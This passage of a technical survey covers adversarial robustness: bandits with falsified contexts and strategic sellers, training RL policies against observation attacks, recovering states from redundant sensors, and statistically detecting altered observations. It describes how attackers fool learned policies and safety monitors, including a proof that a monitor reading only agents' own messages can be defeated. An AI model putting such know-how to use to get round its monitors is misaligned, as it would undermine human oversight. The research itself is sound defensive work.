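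The algorithm considers every context within $\Delta$ of the one it received. One version, MaxMinUCB, picks the arm with the best worst-case reward, and another, MinWD, picks the arm with the smallest worst-case regret. The two can pick different arms, for example when there are two possible contexts and the first arm gives a reward of 0.4 in both, while the second gives 0.3 in one and 0.9 in the other. If the algorithm knows these rewards, MaxMinUCB picks the first arm, which guarantees 0.4. MinWD picks the second, which is at most 0.1 worse than the best choice, whereas the first could be 0.5 worse.

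Regret can still grow in proportion to $T$, because the algorithm never knows the true context when it chooses. Yang and Ren show that this linear part is no larger than for an algorithm that optimised the same worst case with full knowledge of the rewards. A news site could move closer to this setting by checking profiles against a trusted source after each visit and correcting its log.

### Sellers who misreport their own products

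Sometimes the arms themselves falsify their features. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits*, by Kleine Buening and colleagues, studies sellers who describe their own products and want the algorithm to choose them as often as possible. No attack budget limits how much they can falsify, but they do not want to harm the platform. If the platform uses LinUCB or RobustBandit, every seller exaggerates in equilibrium, all the products look equally good, and regret grows in proportion to $T$.

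Their remedy is to remove sellers whose products earn much less than the descriptions imply. If the platform knows $\theta$, it removes seller $i$ for good once

$$\sum_{s}\theta^\top x_{s,i}>\sum_{s}r_s+2\sqrt{n_i\log T},$$

where $x_{s,i}$ is the reported vector and both sums run over the $n_i$ rounds in which the platform chose this seller. The last term allows for bad luck. Over a million rounds, a seller who overstates the expected reward by 0.3 can expect removal after about 610 choices. One who overstates it by 0.03 lasts about 61,000, but gains less from each lie.

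When $\theta$ is unknown, the platform keeps a separate estimate for each seller and replaces the left-hand side with a cautious prediction of the rewards. It has to use the predictions it made at the time, because a new estimate fitted to all the records would adapt to the lies and hide the discrepancy. With $K$ sellers, a truthful seller can gain at most about $d\sqrt{KT}$ extra choices by starting to lie, and regret is of the same order if everyone is truthful. The regret guarantee that covers every equilibrium is weaker, of order $dK^2\sqrt{KT}$. With $d=5$ and a million rounds, and ignoring constant factors, this bound exceeds the number of rounds when there are more than eight sellers.

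In simulations with five sellers who adjusted their descriptions over 20 runs of 10,000 rounds, LinUCB did better than the new method at first, while the sellers were truthful. By the end, LinUCB did almost as badly as choosing at random, whereas the new method's regret barely changed. The sellers still misreported their features but gained little from it. *COBRA* (2025) also gives an algorithm for this problem that makes truthful reporting an equilibrium.

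These guarantees depend on who controls the descriptions. The proofs for the removal rule assume that no seller makes a product look worse than it is, because occasional understatement can make some manipulation impossible to detect. An outsider who could edit a seller's description could also exaggerate the product until the platform removed it.

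## Training a policy to withstand altered observations

A bandit algorithm can make up for false records by exploring more, but a trained policy with fixed weights no longer explores, so its developers have to prepare it for altered observations before deployment. Because the best defence is hard to compute, they rely on training methods that raise the return under attack but are not guaranteed to find it.

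The simplest method is to alter some observations during training and let the policy learn from the results. Zhang and colleagues tried this in their 2020 paper on SA-MDPs, and it worked poorly. They attacked half of the training steps of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Without an attack, the resulting policy earned a return of 174, compared with 3,168 for a policy trained normally. Under the strongest of five attacks, it earned 42, compared with 734. In their 2021 paper on learned attacks, Zhang and colleagues tested a similar policy that earned 2,755 without an attack. Under attack it earned 291, less than half as much as a normally trained policy.

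### Penalising changes in the action

The 2020 paper's own method limits how much a false observation can change the policy's choice of action. A bound on the lost return justifies this method. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Let $\delta$ be the largest such distance between $\pi(\cdot\mid s)$ and $\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde o)$ over all states $s$ and permitted observations $\tilde o\in B(s)$.

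Imagine two copies of the victim that start in the same state, one with true observations and one under attack. Their random draws can be linked so that at each step they choose the same action with probability at least $1-\delta$. While they agree, they pass through the same states and earn the same rewards. The chance that they first disagree at step $t$ is at most $\delta$. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, their returns from that step onwards differ by at most $2R/(1-\gamma)$. Adding up the discounted losses gives

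$$V^\pi(s)-\tilde V(s)\;\le\;\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\delta\,\frac{2R}{1-\gamma}=\frac{2R\,\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The theorem of Zhang and colleagues has $1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ in place of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, a difference of 1% at $\gamma=0.99$.

Two returns cannot differ by more than $2R/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only when $\delta<1-\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this means every permitted observation must shift less than 1% of the probability from some actions to others. The bound therefore gives developers a reason to reduce $\delta$, but it rarely provides a usable guarantee.

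For training, the method replaces the total variation distance with the KL divergence, which limits it: the distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Robot policies usually draw each action from a normal distribution with a mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ and a fixed covariance $\Sigma$. The KL divergence is then half the squared distance between the two means, measured in standard deviations, and the training loss becomes

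$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{PPO}}(\theta)+\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_s\max_{\tilde o\in B(s)}\big(\mu_\theta(\tilde o)-\mu_\theta(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu_\theta(\tilde o)-\mu_\theta(s)\big),$$

where $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty. For DQN, which picks the action with the highest estimated value, the penalty applies when a permitted observation lets another action overtake the original choice or come close to it.

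The maximum inside the sum makes training slower. A plain gradient search that starts at the true observation can't find it, because the penalty and its gradient are both zero there. One solution is to add random noise to the search, and another is to compute an upper limit on the penalty from how much each layer's output can change. For example, if a unit in the network computes $2x_1-x_2$ and each input can change by 0.1, its output can change by at most 0.3. Repeating such calculations layer by layer gives a range that contains every output the attacker could cause, though it may be much wider than the true range.

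With the noisy search, the penalty raised Walker2d's return under the strongest attack from 914 to 2,468 when the attacker could change each number in the robot's normalised state by up to 0.05. For Humanoid, a simulated robot with 376 numbers in its state, the return under attack rose from 884 to 6,074 with a limit of 0.075, and the return without an attack rose from 5,271 to 6,624.

A policy whose actions change only slightly when its observations are altered can still fail if it operates where slight changes are dangerous. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, give the example of two routes home, one of which passes close to a bomb. A stronger penalty on changes in action pushes the policy towards ignoring its observations, not towards the safer route, and with $\kappa=1$ the ordinary return on Hopper fell to 1,436.

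### Training against a learned attacker

To discourage dangerous routes, the method in the 2021 paper alternates between training the policy and training an attacker. It first freezes the attacker's network and updates the policy on the false observations that the attacker produces. It then freezes the policy and updates the attacker. The policy has to be updated on the false observations because Zhang and colleagues found that using the true states gave worse policies.

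The policy faces a POMDP when the attacker is frozen. Memory helps in a POMDP, so the developers can use a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past inputs from step to step. Even with this memory, the policy's worst return on Ant was only 716, compared with 2,511 for a policy trained with the smoothness penalty alone. Ant's state contains 111 numbers, which gives the attacker many ways to exploit the network's sensitivity. Combining the recurrent network, the learned attacker and the penalty raised the worst return to 3,765.

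That figure was the lowest across six kinds of attack, including hundreds of separately trained attackers. When Liang and colleagues later tested this kind of policy with Sun and colleagues' director-and-actor attack, its return on Ant fell to 220.

In the three-state example, a policy that withstands one attack can fail against another. The attack on the ordinary policy reports state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when it is 2 or 3. A victim that trains against this attack can learn to decode the reports, moving when it sees state 2 and staying when it sees state 1, and then earns 100 from every start. If the attacker instead reports state 1 when the true state is 1, and state 2 when it is 2 or 3, the same victim earns nothing from any start.

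The best response to the new attack is to move when state 1 is reported and stay when state 2 is reported, as the ordinary policy does. The first attack then reduces that policy's return to 0 again. If both sides always played their best response, training would cycle and the worst-case return would stay at 0. Smaller updates may avoid this cycle, but alternating training doesn't guarantee it.

Liang and colleagues' Hopper results also depend on the attacker. A policy trained against the 2021 paper's attacker had a return of 1,772 under that kind of attack and 1,232 under Sun and colleagues' newer attack. A policy trained against the newer attacker had a return of 2,521 under the newer attack and 1,529 under the older one. In both cases, developers who tested the policy only against the attacker it was trained with would overestimate its worst return.

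### Training without an attacker

Training an attacker also takes time. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, avoid it with a method called RADIAL, which uses the layer-by-layer ranges directly. For DQN, let $a$ be the chosen action and $y$ an alternative, let $D_y$ be the amount by which the value of $a$ exceeds that of $y$ (or zero), and let $\underline Q$ and $\overline Q$ be the ends of each action's range. The added loss is

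$$\sum_y D_y\,\max\!\big(0,\;\overline Q(y)-\underline Q(a)+\tfrac12 D_y\big).$$

Suppose the chosen action has a value of 10 and a range from 9 to 11. An alternative with a value of 8 and a range from 6.5 to 9.5 adds $2\times1.5=3$ to the loss. An alternative with a value of 9.9 and a range from 8.4 to 11.4 overlaps the chosen action's range far more but adds only about 0.25, because switching to it would lower the value by only 0.1.

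RADIAL's training on Atari games took 17 hours, compared with 35 for the smoothness penalty. Both methods trained policies to withstand changes of one shade of grey per pixel. In the game RoadRunner, RADIAL's policy scored 44,495 without an attack and 23,820 when a gradient attack changed pixels by up to five shades. The policy trained with the smoothness penalty scored 45,870 without an attack and 3,350 under the same attack. In Fruitbot, a game with randomly generated levels, RADIAL also protected its policy on new levels, where it scored 25.8 under the five-shade attack, compared with 8.5 for an ordinary policy.

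However, RADIAL compares actions one step at a time and doesn't estimate the effects of later false observations. In Liang and colleagues' tests, its RoadRunner policy scored 38,576 under a gradient attack of three shades but only 1,290 under Sun and colleagues' attack, which plans ahead.

Their own method, WocaR, estimates the long-term damage. It trains a second value network on the equation

$$\underline Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\min_{a'\in\mathcal A(s')}\underline Q(s',a'),$$

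where $\mathcal A(s')$ contains every action that some permitted observation could trigger in state $s'$. This is the worst-case equation for a fixed policy, rewritten in terms of actions instead of observations. The network can learn from steps that the policy has already recorded, so no attacker has to collect new ones. The policy then trains to raise a weighted sum of its ordinary and worst-case values. WocaR also uses a smoothness penalty, which is larger in states where the best and worst actions differ a lot in value.

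The layer-by-layer ranges may put actions into $\mathcal A(s')$ that no permitted observation can trigger. An exact solution would then be a cautious underestimate of the true worst case. The trained network only approximates this solution, so its output isn't a guarantee.

On the same hardware, training a Hopper policy took 2.3 hours and 2 million steps with WocaR, 3.0 hours and 2 million steps with the smoothness penalty, and 5.6 hours and 5 million steps with alternating training.

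### What robustness costs without an attack

Liang and colleagues compared these methods on four robots. Each cell shows the average return without an attack and the lowest average return across five kinds of attack, including random noise and two learned attacks. The budgets limit how much an attack can change each number in the normalised state.

| Training method | Hopper (0.075) | Walker2d (0.05) | HalfCheetah (0.15) | Ant (0.15) |
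|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 → 160 | 4,472 → 804 | 7,117 → −660 | 5,687 → −2,580 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,705 → 856 | 4,487 → 1,042 | 3,632 → 2,512 | 4,292 → −1,296 |
| Alternating, 2021 attacker | 3,291 → 1,232 | 3,842 → 1,224 | 6,157 → 2,576 | 5,359 → 220 |
| Alternating, Sun's attacker | 3,449 → 1,529 | 4,178 → 2,248 | 6,289 → 3,840 | 5,469 → 2,986 |
| RADIAL | 3,740 → 1,439 | 5,251 → 1,395 | 4,724 → 2,674 | 5,076 → 1,544 |
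| WocaR | 3,616 → 2,390 | 4,156 → 2,722 | 6,032 → 4,269 | 5,596 → 3,164 |

The trade-off is clearest in HalfCheetah, where the smoothness penalty reduced the ordinary return by 49% and WocaR reduced it by 15%. A robust policy has to act acceptably in every state that an observation might represent, so it can't take full advantage when the observation is accurate. When Liang and colleagues gave the worst-case value more weight in WocaR's training, the return under attack rose and the ordinary return fell.

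On Hopper, by contrast, several robust policies earned higher returns than the ordinary policy even without an attack. But some apparent gains come from longer training. On Walker2d, RADIAL's return of 5,251 without an attack took about twice as many training steps as ordinary PPO used, and with equal training its return was 2,143.

Whether robust training is worth the return it loses when there is no attack depends on how often attacks happen and how strong they are. If only the average return matters, WocaR beats ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah once the attacker is present in more than 18% of runs. On Ant, where WocaR loses almost no return, the threshold is 1.6%. In tests by Oikarinen and colleagues on HalfCheetah, the ordinary policy had a higher return than the RADIAL policy under a one-step attack with a budget of 0.075 (5,180 against 4,480), but a lower one at a budget of 0.15 (1,484 against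 4,009).

### False observations linked over time

The permitted sets in these tests let the attacker push a reading up at one step and down at the next. Many real errors change gradually, such as a GPS reading that drifts. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, study attacks in which the perturbations at different steps depend on each other. If $p_t$ is the change to the observation at step $t$, such a link can take the form

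$$\|p_t-p_{t-1}\|\le\bar\epsilon .$$

Linked attacks are more restricted than unlinked ones with the same budget per step, so linking can't lower a policy's true worst-case return. If a policy does worse under a linked attack than under an unlinked one, the unlinked attack was not the worst available.

Their method, GRAD, treats training as a zero-sum game with incomplete information and looks for an approximate equilibrium. In the three-state example, a victim could avoid going round in circles by training against an even mixture of the two attacks. Each of the two decoding policies averages 50 against this mixture, while always staying earns 66.7 when the three starts are equally likely. In tests on simulated robots, GRAD withstood both linked and unlinked attacks better than earlier methods.

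*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) adds safety constraints. Its robots earn rewards for moving well and incur costs for entering dangerous areas or speeding. TCRL estimates the highest long-term cost that false observations could lead to, using an equation like WocaR's with a maximum over actions. The formula for the training target contains a minimum, which appears to be a misprint. TCRL then trains the policy to keep the estimated cost below a safety limit.

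Two further constraints on the rewards are meant to stop an attacker from predicting future rewards from past ones. One limits the correlation between rewards at nearby steps, and the other prevents sudden changes in the spread of recent rewards.

The linked attack in these tests becomes less restricted over time, because its limit on the difference between perturbations follows the rule $\bar\epsilon_t=\bar\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\|p_{t-1}\|$. Two perturbations of size at most $\epsilon$ can't differ by more than $2\epsilon$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and perturbations of full size, the limit reaches $2\epsilon$ after at most 20 steps and then has no effect. The table shows average reward and safety cost for a ball and a car on two tasks.

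| Task | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, linked attack | TCRL, no attack | TCRL, linked attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 808 / 7.8 | 631 / 75.4 | 669 / 0 | 709 / 3.8 |
| Ball, run | 1,132 / 4.6 | 1,058 / 241.5 | 1,032 / 0 | 1,155 / 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 175 / 0.2 | 151 / 2.7 | 161 / 0 | 177 / 2.4 |
| Car, run | 814 / 0 | 684 / 30.8 | 760 / 0 | 900 / 0.2 |

TCRL kept costs low, but its reward was higher under attack than without one in all four tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the policy's cautious behaviour. The higher reward also means that the attack was far from the worst case. The attacker aimed to lower the reward and raise the cost, with less weight on the cost, so it would have done better by showing the robot its true state.

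The reason given for the reward constraints is also untested, because the attacker in these tests chose its changes using estimates of future reward and cost rather than by predicting rewards from past rewards. Removing the constraints lowered the car's reward on the run task from 900 to 745, so they affect training.

TCRL's results again depend on the attacker. Under an attack designed only to raise the safety cost, a policy trained on that attack had lower costs than TCRL in all four tasks. In the ball's circle task, its cost was 8.6, compared with 15.6 for TCRL. Under the linked attack, that policy's cost rose to 25.3, compared with 3.8 for TCRL.

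### Keeping the task learnable

Training against a strong attacker can fail because the policy never earns enough reward to learn from. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a narrow bridge. The robot can recover from badly distorted observations in open terrain, but the same distortion makes it impossible to cross the bridge. If the attack is weak enough for the robot to cross, the robot learns little from it in open terrain.

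They therefore adjust the strength of the attack to the situation. An attack preserves a fraction $\alpha$ of the reward if, for every state and action,

$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a)\ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\big(Q_{\text{true}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big).$$

Each $Q$ is the highest return that a policy could earn if it were adapted to one of three conditions: this attack, the worst permitted attack, or true observations. If the best return is 100 with true observations and 20 under the worst attack, the best return under an attack with $\alpha=0.6$ must be at least 68.

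The choice of $\alpha$ also affects which routes the policy learns. Roughly, a safer action becomes preferable when its advantage under the worst attack exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times its disadvantage without an attack. For $\alpha=0.6$, this factor is 1.5. If the permitted set is so large that the worst attack removes all reward on every route, no route is safer than another, and the policy gains nothing by avoiding the bridge.

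The best returns are unknown in large environments, so the method estimates them with value networks for a slowly updated copy of the policy. At each step it checks 40 attack strengths and finds the largest that meets the condition for this copy. It then draws a strength at random, usually below that limit, and uses a standard attack to choose the direction.

Schott and colleagues started from a trained HalfCheetah policy and continued training it under attack for 30 million steps. Policies trained at a single attack strength did well only near that strength. Drawing the strength uniformly at random helped over a wider range, but the method with $\alpha=0.6$ received more reward at every strength tested and also without an attack. The tests covered one robot, with three training runs per setting. The main attack used gradients to find the observation whose resulting action had the lowest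 estimated value, so the results don't show how the policies would perform against a learned attacker that plans ahead.

### Changes outside the permitted set

All these methods prepare a policy for a particular permitted set. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of work from 2021 to 2025, still lists generalisation, computing requirements and scaling to larger systems among the main open problems. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) took Atari policies trained with the smoothness penalty or RADIAL and tested them on images that were rotated, had altered brightness or contrast, or contained compression artefacts. Ordinary policies withstood these changes better than the specially trained ones.

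A visible change in brightness, such as a tenth of the scale, shifts each pixel by about 25 shades, far outside a budget of one shade per pixel. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that terms such as "robustness" and "certified defense" can mislead people who don't know these limits, and they suggest extending RADIAL to changes in brightness and contrast. Defending against a printed patch requires yet another set of permitted changes, such as the one in *CertVLA*.

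## Recovering the true state from redundant sensors

A policy trained to withstand altered observations still has to act on them. Control engineers instead install more sensors than the system needs, so that they can compute the true state even when some readings are false. An ordinary policy can then act on the recovered state. Here the attacker may change the readings of a few sensors by any amount but can't touch the others, whereas in the training methods the attacker may change every number slightly.

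### Three thermometers

Suppose an attacker controls one of three thermometers in a cold store at 4 °C. If the attacker's thermometer reads 40 and the other two read 4, the average is 16, but the median is still 4. If the other two differ slightly, say 3.9 and 4.1, the median stays between those two values whatever the attacker's thermometer reads.

Now suppose the attacker controls two thermometers and sets both to −18. The readings are 4, −18 and −18. The same readings would appear if the store were at −18 and the attacker had set only the first thermometer, to 4. Any rule gives a single answer for these readings, so it is wrong in at least one of the two cases. Even a defender who knew that exactly two thermometers were false couldn't find the temperature, because the attacker could make all three readings different and any one of them might be true. To tolerate $s$ false thermometers,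 a defender needs at least $2s+1$.

### Sensors that measure different things

A defender who knows how the system moves can also check sensors against one another when they measure different quantities. For a car driving at constant speed on a straight road, the state is its position and speed, and each second the position increases by the distance travelled at that speed. Suppose two GPS receivers measure the position and a wheel sensor measures the speed. If the first receiver reports 0, 10 and 20 metres in successive seconds, the second reports 0, 13 and 26, and the wheel sensor reads 10 metres per second, the second receiver disagrees with the other two sensors.

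But the wheel sensor can't always show which receiver is right. If one receiver reports positions of 0, 10, 20 and the other reports 100, 110, 120, both imply a speed of 10. Adding a hundred more wheel sensors wouldn't help, because they also measure only speed.

Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, found the general condition for linear systems of the form

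$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t,\qquad y_t=Cx_t+e_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $y_t$ lists the readings of $p$ sensors, and $e_t$ is the attack, which is zero for every true sensor. A defender can recover the state despite any $s$ false sensors exactly when removing any $2s$ sensors still leaves enough to determine the state.

The number is $2s$ because the defender doesn't know which sensors are false. The defender looks for $p-s$ sensors whose readings all fit one path of the system. Up to $s$ of these may be false, so the group may contain only $p-2s$ true sensors. If those alone determine the state, the path must be the true one. Conversely, suppose only $2s$ sensors respond to the difference between two states. The attacker can make $s$ of them report the wrong state. The readings would be the same if that state were true and the other $s$ sensors were false. The two GPS receivers are an example with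 $s=1$.

The same test works for one part of the state. The table shows what a defender can recover about the car when one sensor's readings may be false.

| Sensors | Position | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 GPS receivers | No | No |
| 2 GPS receivers, 1 wheel sensor | No | Yes |
| 1 GPS receiver, 10 wheel sensors | No | Yes |
| 3 GPS receivers | Yes | Yes |

No system can tolerate false readings from half or more of its sensors. Fawzi and colleagues proved that almost all linear systems tolerate any smaller number, once the defender has readings from as many time steps as there are numbers in the state. The car with two receivers and a wheel sensor is an exception because the wheel sensor doesn't respond to position. Engineered systems often contain exact zeros like this one, which almost never occur in randomly chosen matrices.

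A controller can sometimes remove the zero. Suppose the controller brings the car to rest at position 0 by setting each new speed to half the old speed minus 0.05 times the position. If the wheel sensor reads 10 and then 5, the car was at position 0 at the first reading. If it reads 10 and then 0, the car was at 100. Readings over time from any one of the three sensors now determine the whole state, so the system tolerates one false sensor. Fawzi and colleagues proved that engineers can usually reach the maximum tolerance this way while still choosing almost freely how the system settles. The controller itself needs true readings. It could get them through a wired link, for example, while the attacker alters the wireless readings sent to a remote supervisor.

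They also showed that if any controller can stabilise the system using attacked readings, a defender can recover the state from the same readings. Engineers can therefore design the recovery and the controller separately.

These results assume that the attacker controls the same sensors throughout. Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity in control problems*, consider this realistic because taking over a sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state.

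### Searching for the false sensors

The condition determines when recovery is possible, but the defender still has to find the false sensors. The direct method is to discard each possible set of $s$ sensors in turn and check whether the remaining sensors' readings fit a single path.

| Sensors | Most false sensors tolerable | Sets to check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 210 |
| 20 | 9 | 167,960 |
| 50 | 24 | about $1.2\times10^{14}$ |
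| 100 | 49 | about $10^{29}$ |

A search that checks a million sets of sensors per second takes almost four years for 50 sensors. If at most two of the 50 can give false readings, there are only 1,225 sets to check, so the search is slow mainly when the attacker may control many sensors.

Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem*, prove that finding the smallest set of false sensors is NP-hard. Their proof uses a state $x$ that never changes, with each sensor measuring a different mixture of its entries. The readings are $y=Cx+e$, where $C$ describes the mixtures and $e$ contains the errors in the false sensors. Multiplying the readings by a matrix $F$ with $FC=0$ removes the state and leaves $Fy=Fe$. The defender then needs to find the vector $e$ with the fewest nonzero entries that satisfies this equation, a known NP-hard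 problem called compressed sensing.

Finding out how many false sensors a system tolerates is also hard. Mao and colleagues show that deciding whether a system meets the $2s$ condition is coNP-complete. A designer can prove that a system fails the condition by naming $2s$ sensors whose loss would leave the state undetermined, but no comparably short proof is known for systems that pass.

Many systems avoid both difficulties. The motion of a linear system is a sum of modes, each of which grows or shrinks at its own rate, an eigenvalue of $A$. Suppose that for every rate, there are at least $2s+1$ sensors from which the defender can compute the corresponding part of the state, using each sensor alone. At least $s+1$ of these sensors give the true answer, so a majority vote recovers that part, as with the thermometers. Splitting the readings into these parts takes time proportional to $pn^3$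 for a state with $n$ numbers. When no two independent modes share a rate, as in the car, this voting condition is equivalent to the $2s$ condition. The defender can then check the system and recover the state in polynomial time.

Recovering the state can still be easy when a system fails the voting condition. Mao and colleagues describe a system with two quantities that change at the same rate and three sensors for each. No single sensor can determine both quantities, so the voting condition fails, but taking the median of each group of three sensors recovers the state despite one false sensor. They conjecture that recovery is intractable in general for systems that satisfy only the $2s$ condition. The NP-hardness proof doesn't establish this, because it doesn't require the state to be recoverable.

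Fawzi and colleagues also propose a fast approximation that minimizes the total size of the sensors' disagreements with a candidate state, rather than the number of sensors that disagree. For three identical thermometers, it returns the median reading. It can fail when sensors respond with different strengths. Suppose the true temperature is 4 °C and the first thermometer reports tenths of a degree, so it should read 40. The attacker sets it to 0, while the other two correctly read 4. The total disagreement is 40 at the true temperature but only 8 at 0 °C, so the approximation picks 0 °C. Converting the units fixes this example, but sensors that measure mixtures of several quantities may have no such simple fix.

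In *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks* (2014), Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues kept the exact search but used a logic solver to rule out many sets at once. This cut the running time about tenfold in simulations.

### Noise and inaccurate models

A sensor that determines the state in theory may be useless in practice. Suppose engineers fit the uncontrolled car's model to data, and a small error makes the next speed appear to depend on the position with a coefficient of 0.0001 instead of 0. The $2s$ condition then implies that two GPS receivers and a wheel sensor tolerate one false sensor. But to find the position from the speeds, the defender must divide the difference between successive speeds by 0.0001, so an error of 0.1 in one speed reading becomes an error of 1,000 metres in the position.

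In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) found the same problem in a model of a mobile phone network. Model errors of a fraction of a percent changed the calculated number of tolerable false channels by a factor of three. A designer should therefore specify both how many sensors may be false and how strongly the remaining ones must respond to each change in the state.

Ballotta and colleagues regard the theory as well established for linear systems when the defender can collect several readings before estimating the state. Researchers are still working on recovering the state from each new reading as it arrives, and on recovery with noise or nonlinear motion. In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) used a simplified model to handle bounded noise and a drone's nonlinear motion. Their program generates the states that are plausible given the readings,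 then picks the safe control closest to the autopilot's command. They tested it on real drones.

### What carries over to learned policies

The argument about identical readings applies to any policy, learned or not. If two states can produce the same readings with at most $s$ false sensors in each case, training cannot teach a policy to tell them apart.

Al-Eryani applies the $2s$ condition to a monitor that guards a learned controller and hands control to a simple, verified fallback near the edge of a safe region. The monitor needs to know only whether the state is safe. In the example network, it could tolerate one false channel if it had to recover the full state, two if it had to detect an outage in any cell, and three if it had to track only the total load. Adding the assumption that the attacker couldn't influence three of the counters raised the tolerable number from two to six, which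 was every remaining channel.

When the condition fails, the monitor can still compute every state that fits the readings and switch to the fallback if any of those states is unsafe. Without noise, this preserves safety, but an attacker who pushes the state close to the edge of the safe region can force the switch. The attacker may not need false readings. For example, a phone can create bad radio conditions and report them truthfully, so authenticating its messages doesn't help.

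This theory is hard to apply to cameras because the $2s$ condition needs a known matrix $C$ that turns states into readings, and no such matrix describes how a camera turns a street scene into an image. A neural network has to estimate the state instead. *GUARDIAN* (2026) describes such a controller and assumes a bound on the network's error, which engineers determine by calibration after training. A bound that holds for ordinary images may not hold for images that an attacker has altered.

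Networks that combine several sensors may rely mainly on one of them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five camera-radar networks, altering one sensor's data at a time. Strong blur in the camera image raised one network's average depth error from 2.0 to 10.5, although the radar data were unaltered. Removing 70% of the radar points raised it only to 2.1. An object-detection network lost 25% of its average precision under the blur and 3% when the radar points were missing. These networks withstand radar attacks largely because they rely mainly on the camera. Blur is a crude attack, so a carefully designed image might do more harm.

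Zhou and colleagues recommend that systems with one camera and one radar estimate each sensor's reliability and switch to the other sensor when one fails. This can work when the camera image is blurred, because the defect is visible. But if a false image looks normal and the radar disagrees with it, the system cannot tell which sensor is wrong.

With three kinds of sensor, engineers could train a separate network on each to estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle, then give the policy the median estimate. This would tolerate one false estimate and would not require a linear model. But each network would use data from only one kind of sensor, so its estimates would probably be less accurate when there is no attack.

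A vote also fails if one attack reaches most of the sensors. Three cameras that run the same network may all misread the same printed patch. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes coordinated attacks that create consistent false objects in several kinds of sensor at once. Training a network against an attack on one sensor can make it more vulnerable to attacks through another, according to work cited in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026).

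The same limit applies to software agents. Al-Eryani proves that a monitor reading only the agents' own messages cannot tolerate even one false channel, because the attacker can reach everything the monitor reads. Similarly, three saved notes that all come from one web page count as one source.

### Choosing the sensors

Deciding which sensors to install is hard even without an attacker. In *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024) ask whether a designer with a limited number of distinct observations can keep an agent's expected cost below a given threshold. They prove that this problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. The proof builds on a similar undecidability result for POMDP policies. For agents without memory, the problem is NP-complete if they act deterministically and solvable in polynomial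 space if they may randomize.

In their example, an agent starts in a random cell of a 3 × 3 grid and walks to the bottom right corner. If it always knows its position, it needs 2.25 steps on average. It can match that average with two sensors, one in each of the two cells above the goal, by going down when it detects a sensor and right when it doesn't. If the sensors are instead in the middle and right-hand cells of the top row, the best average is 2.75 steps.

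The cheapest choice has no redundancy. If an attacker silences the sensor directly above the goal, an agent that follows this rule keeps walking into the wall there and never reaches the goal. This happens from six of the eight starting cells.

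## Detecting altered observations and the limits of detection

A system with redundant sensors can override a false reading when most of the other sensors agree, but many systems have only one source for each piece of information. These systems can still check whether their observations look normal and raise an alarm when they don't. Detection matters most when an attacker can make large changes, because training against attacks then helps little. In tests by Franzmeyer and colleagues on simulated control tasks, training an agent in alternation with a learned attacker improved results under large changes by only 8% on average.

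### Two explanations for one sequence

An operator looking at a sequence of observations has two possible explanations. Either the system is running normally, or an attacker is altering what it sees. Raising an alarm when there is no attack is a false alarm, and staying silent during an attack is a miss. Let $P_0(o)$ be the probability of observation $o$ in normal running and $P_1(o)$ its probability under a particular attack. The evidence for the attack after $n$ observations is

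$$\Lambda_n=\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P_1(o_t)}{P_0(o_t)} .$$

If observations depend on earlier ones, both probabilities are conditional on the history. For a fixed number of observations, the Neyman-Pearson theorem shows that no test with the same false-alarm rate misses fewer attacks than comparing this score with a threshold.

Abraham Wald (1945) showed how to run the test without fixing the number of observations beforehand. If $\alpha$ is the acceptable rate of false alarms and $\beta$ the acceptable rate of misses, the operator keeps watching until the score rises above $\ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$, which indicates an attack, or falls below $\ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$, which indicates none.

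In Franzmeyer and colleagues' two-state example, the true state is 1 in a third of episodes, and an attacker who always swaps the two reports reverses the frequencies. Each report of state 1 then adds $\ln 2$ to the score and each report of state 2 subtracts it, so the operator only has to count the reports of each state. For error rates of 1%, Wald's thresholds are $\pm\ln 99$, or about $\pm4.6$, and the score crosses one of them when there are seven more reports of one state than of the other. This takes 21 episodes on average and gives the wrong answer 0.8% of the time. A test that fixes the number of episodes in advance needs about 45.

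The KL divergence shows how close this is to the best possible. For the swapping attack it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_1)=\tfrac13\ln\tfrac{1/3}{2/3}+\tfrac23\ln\tfrac{2/3}{1/3}=\tfrac13\ln 2\approx0.231 .$$

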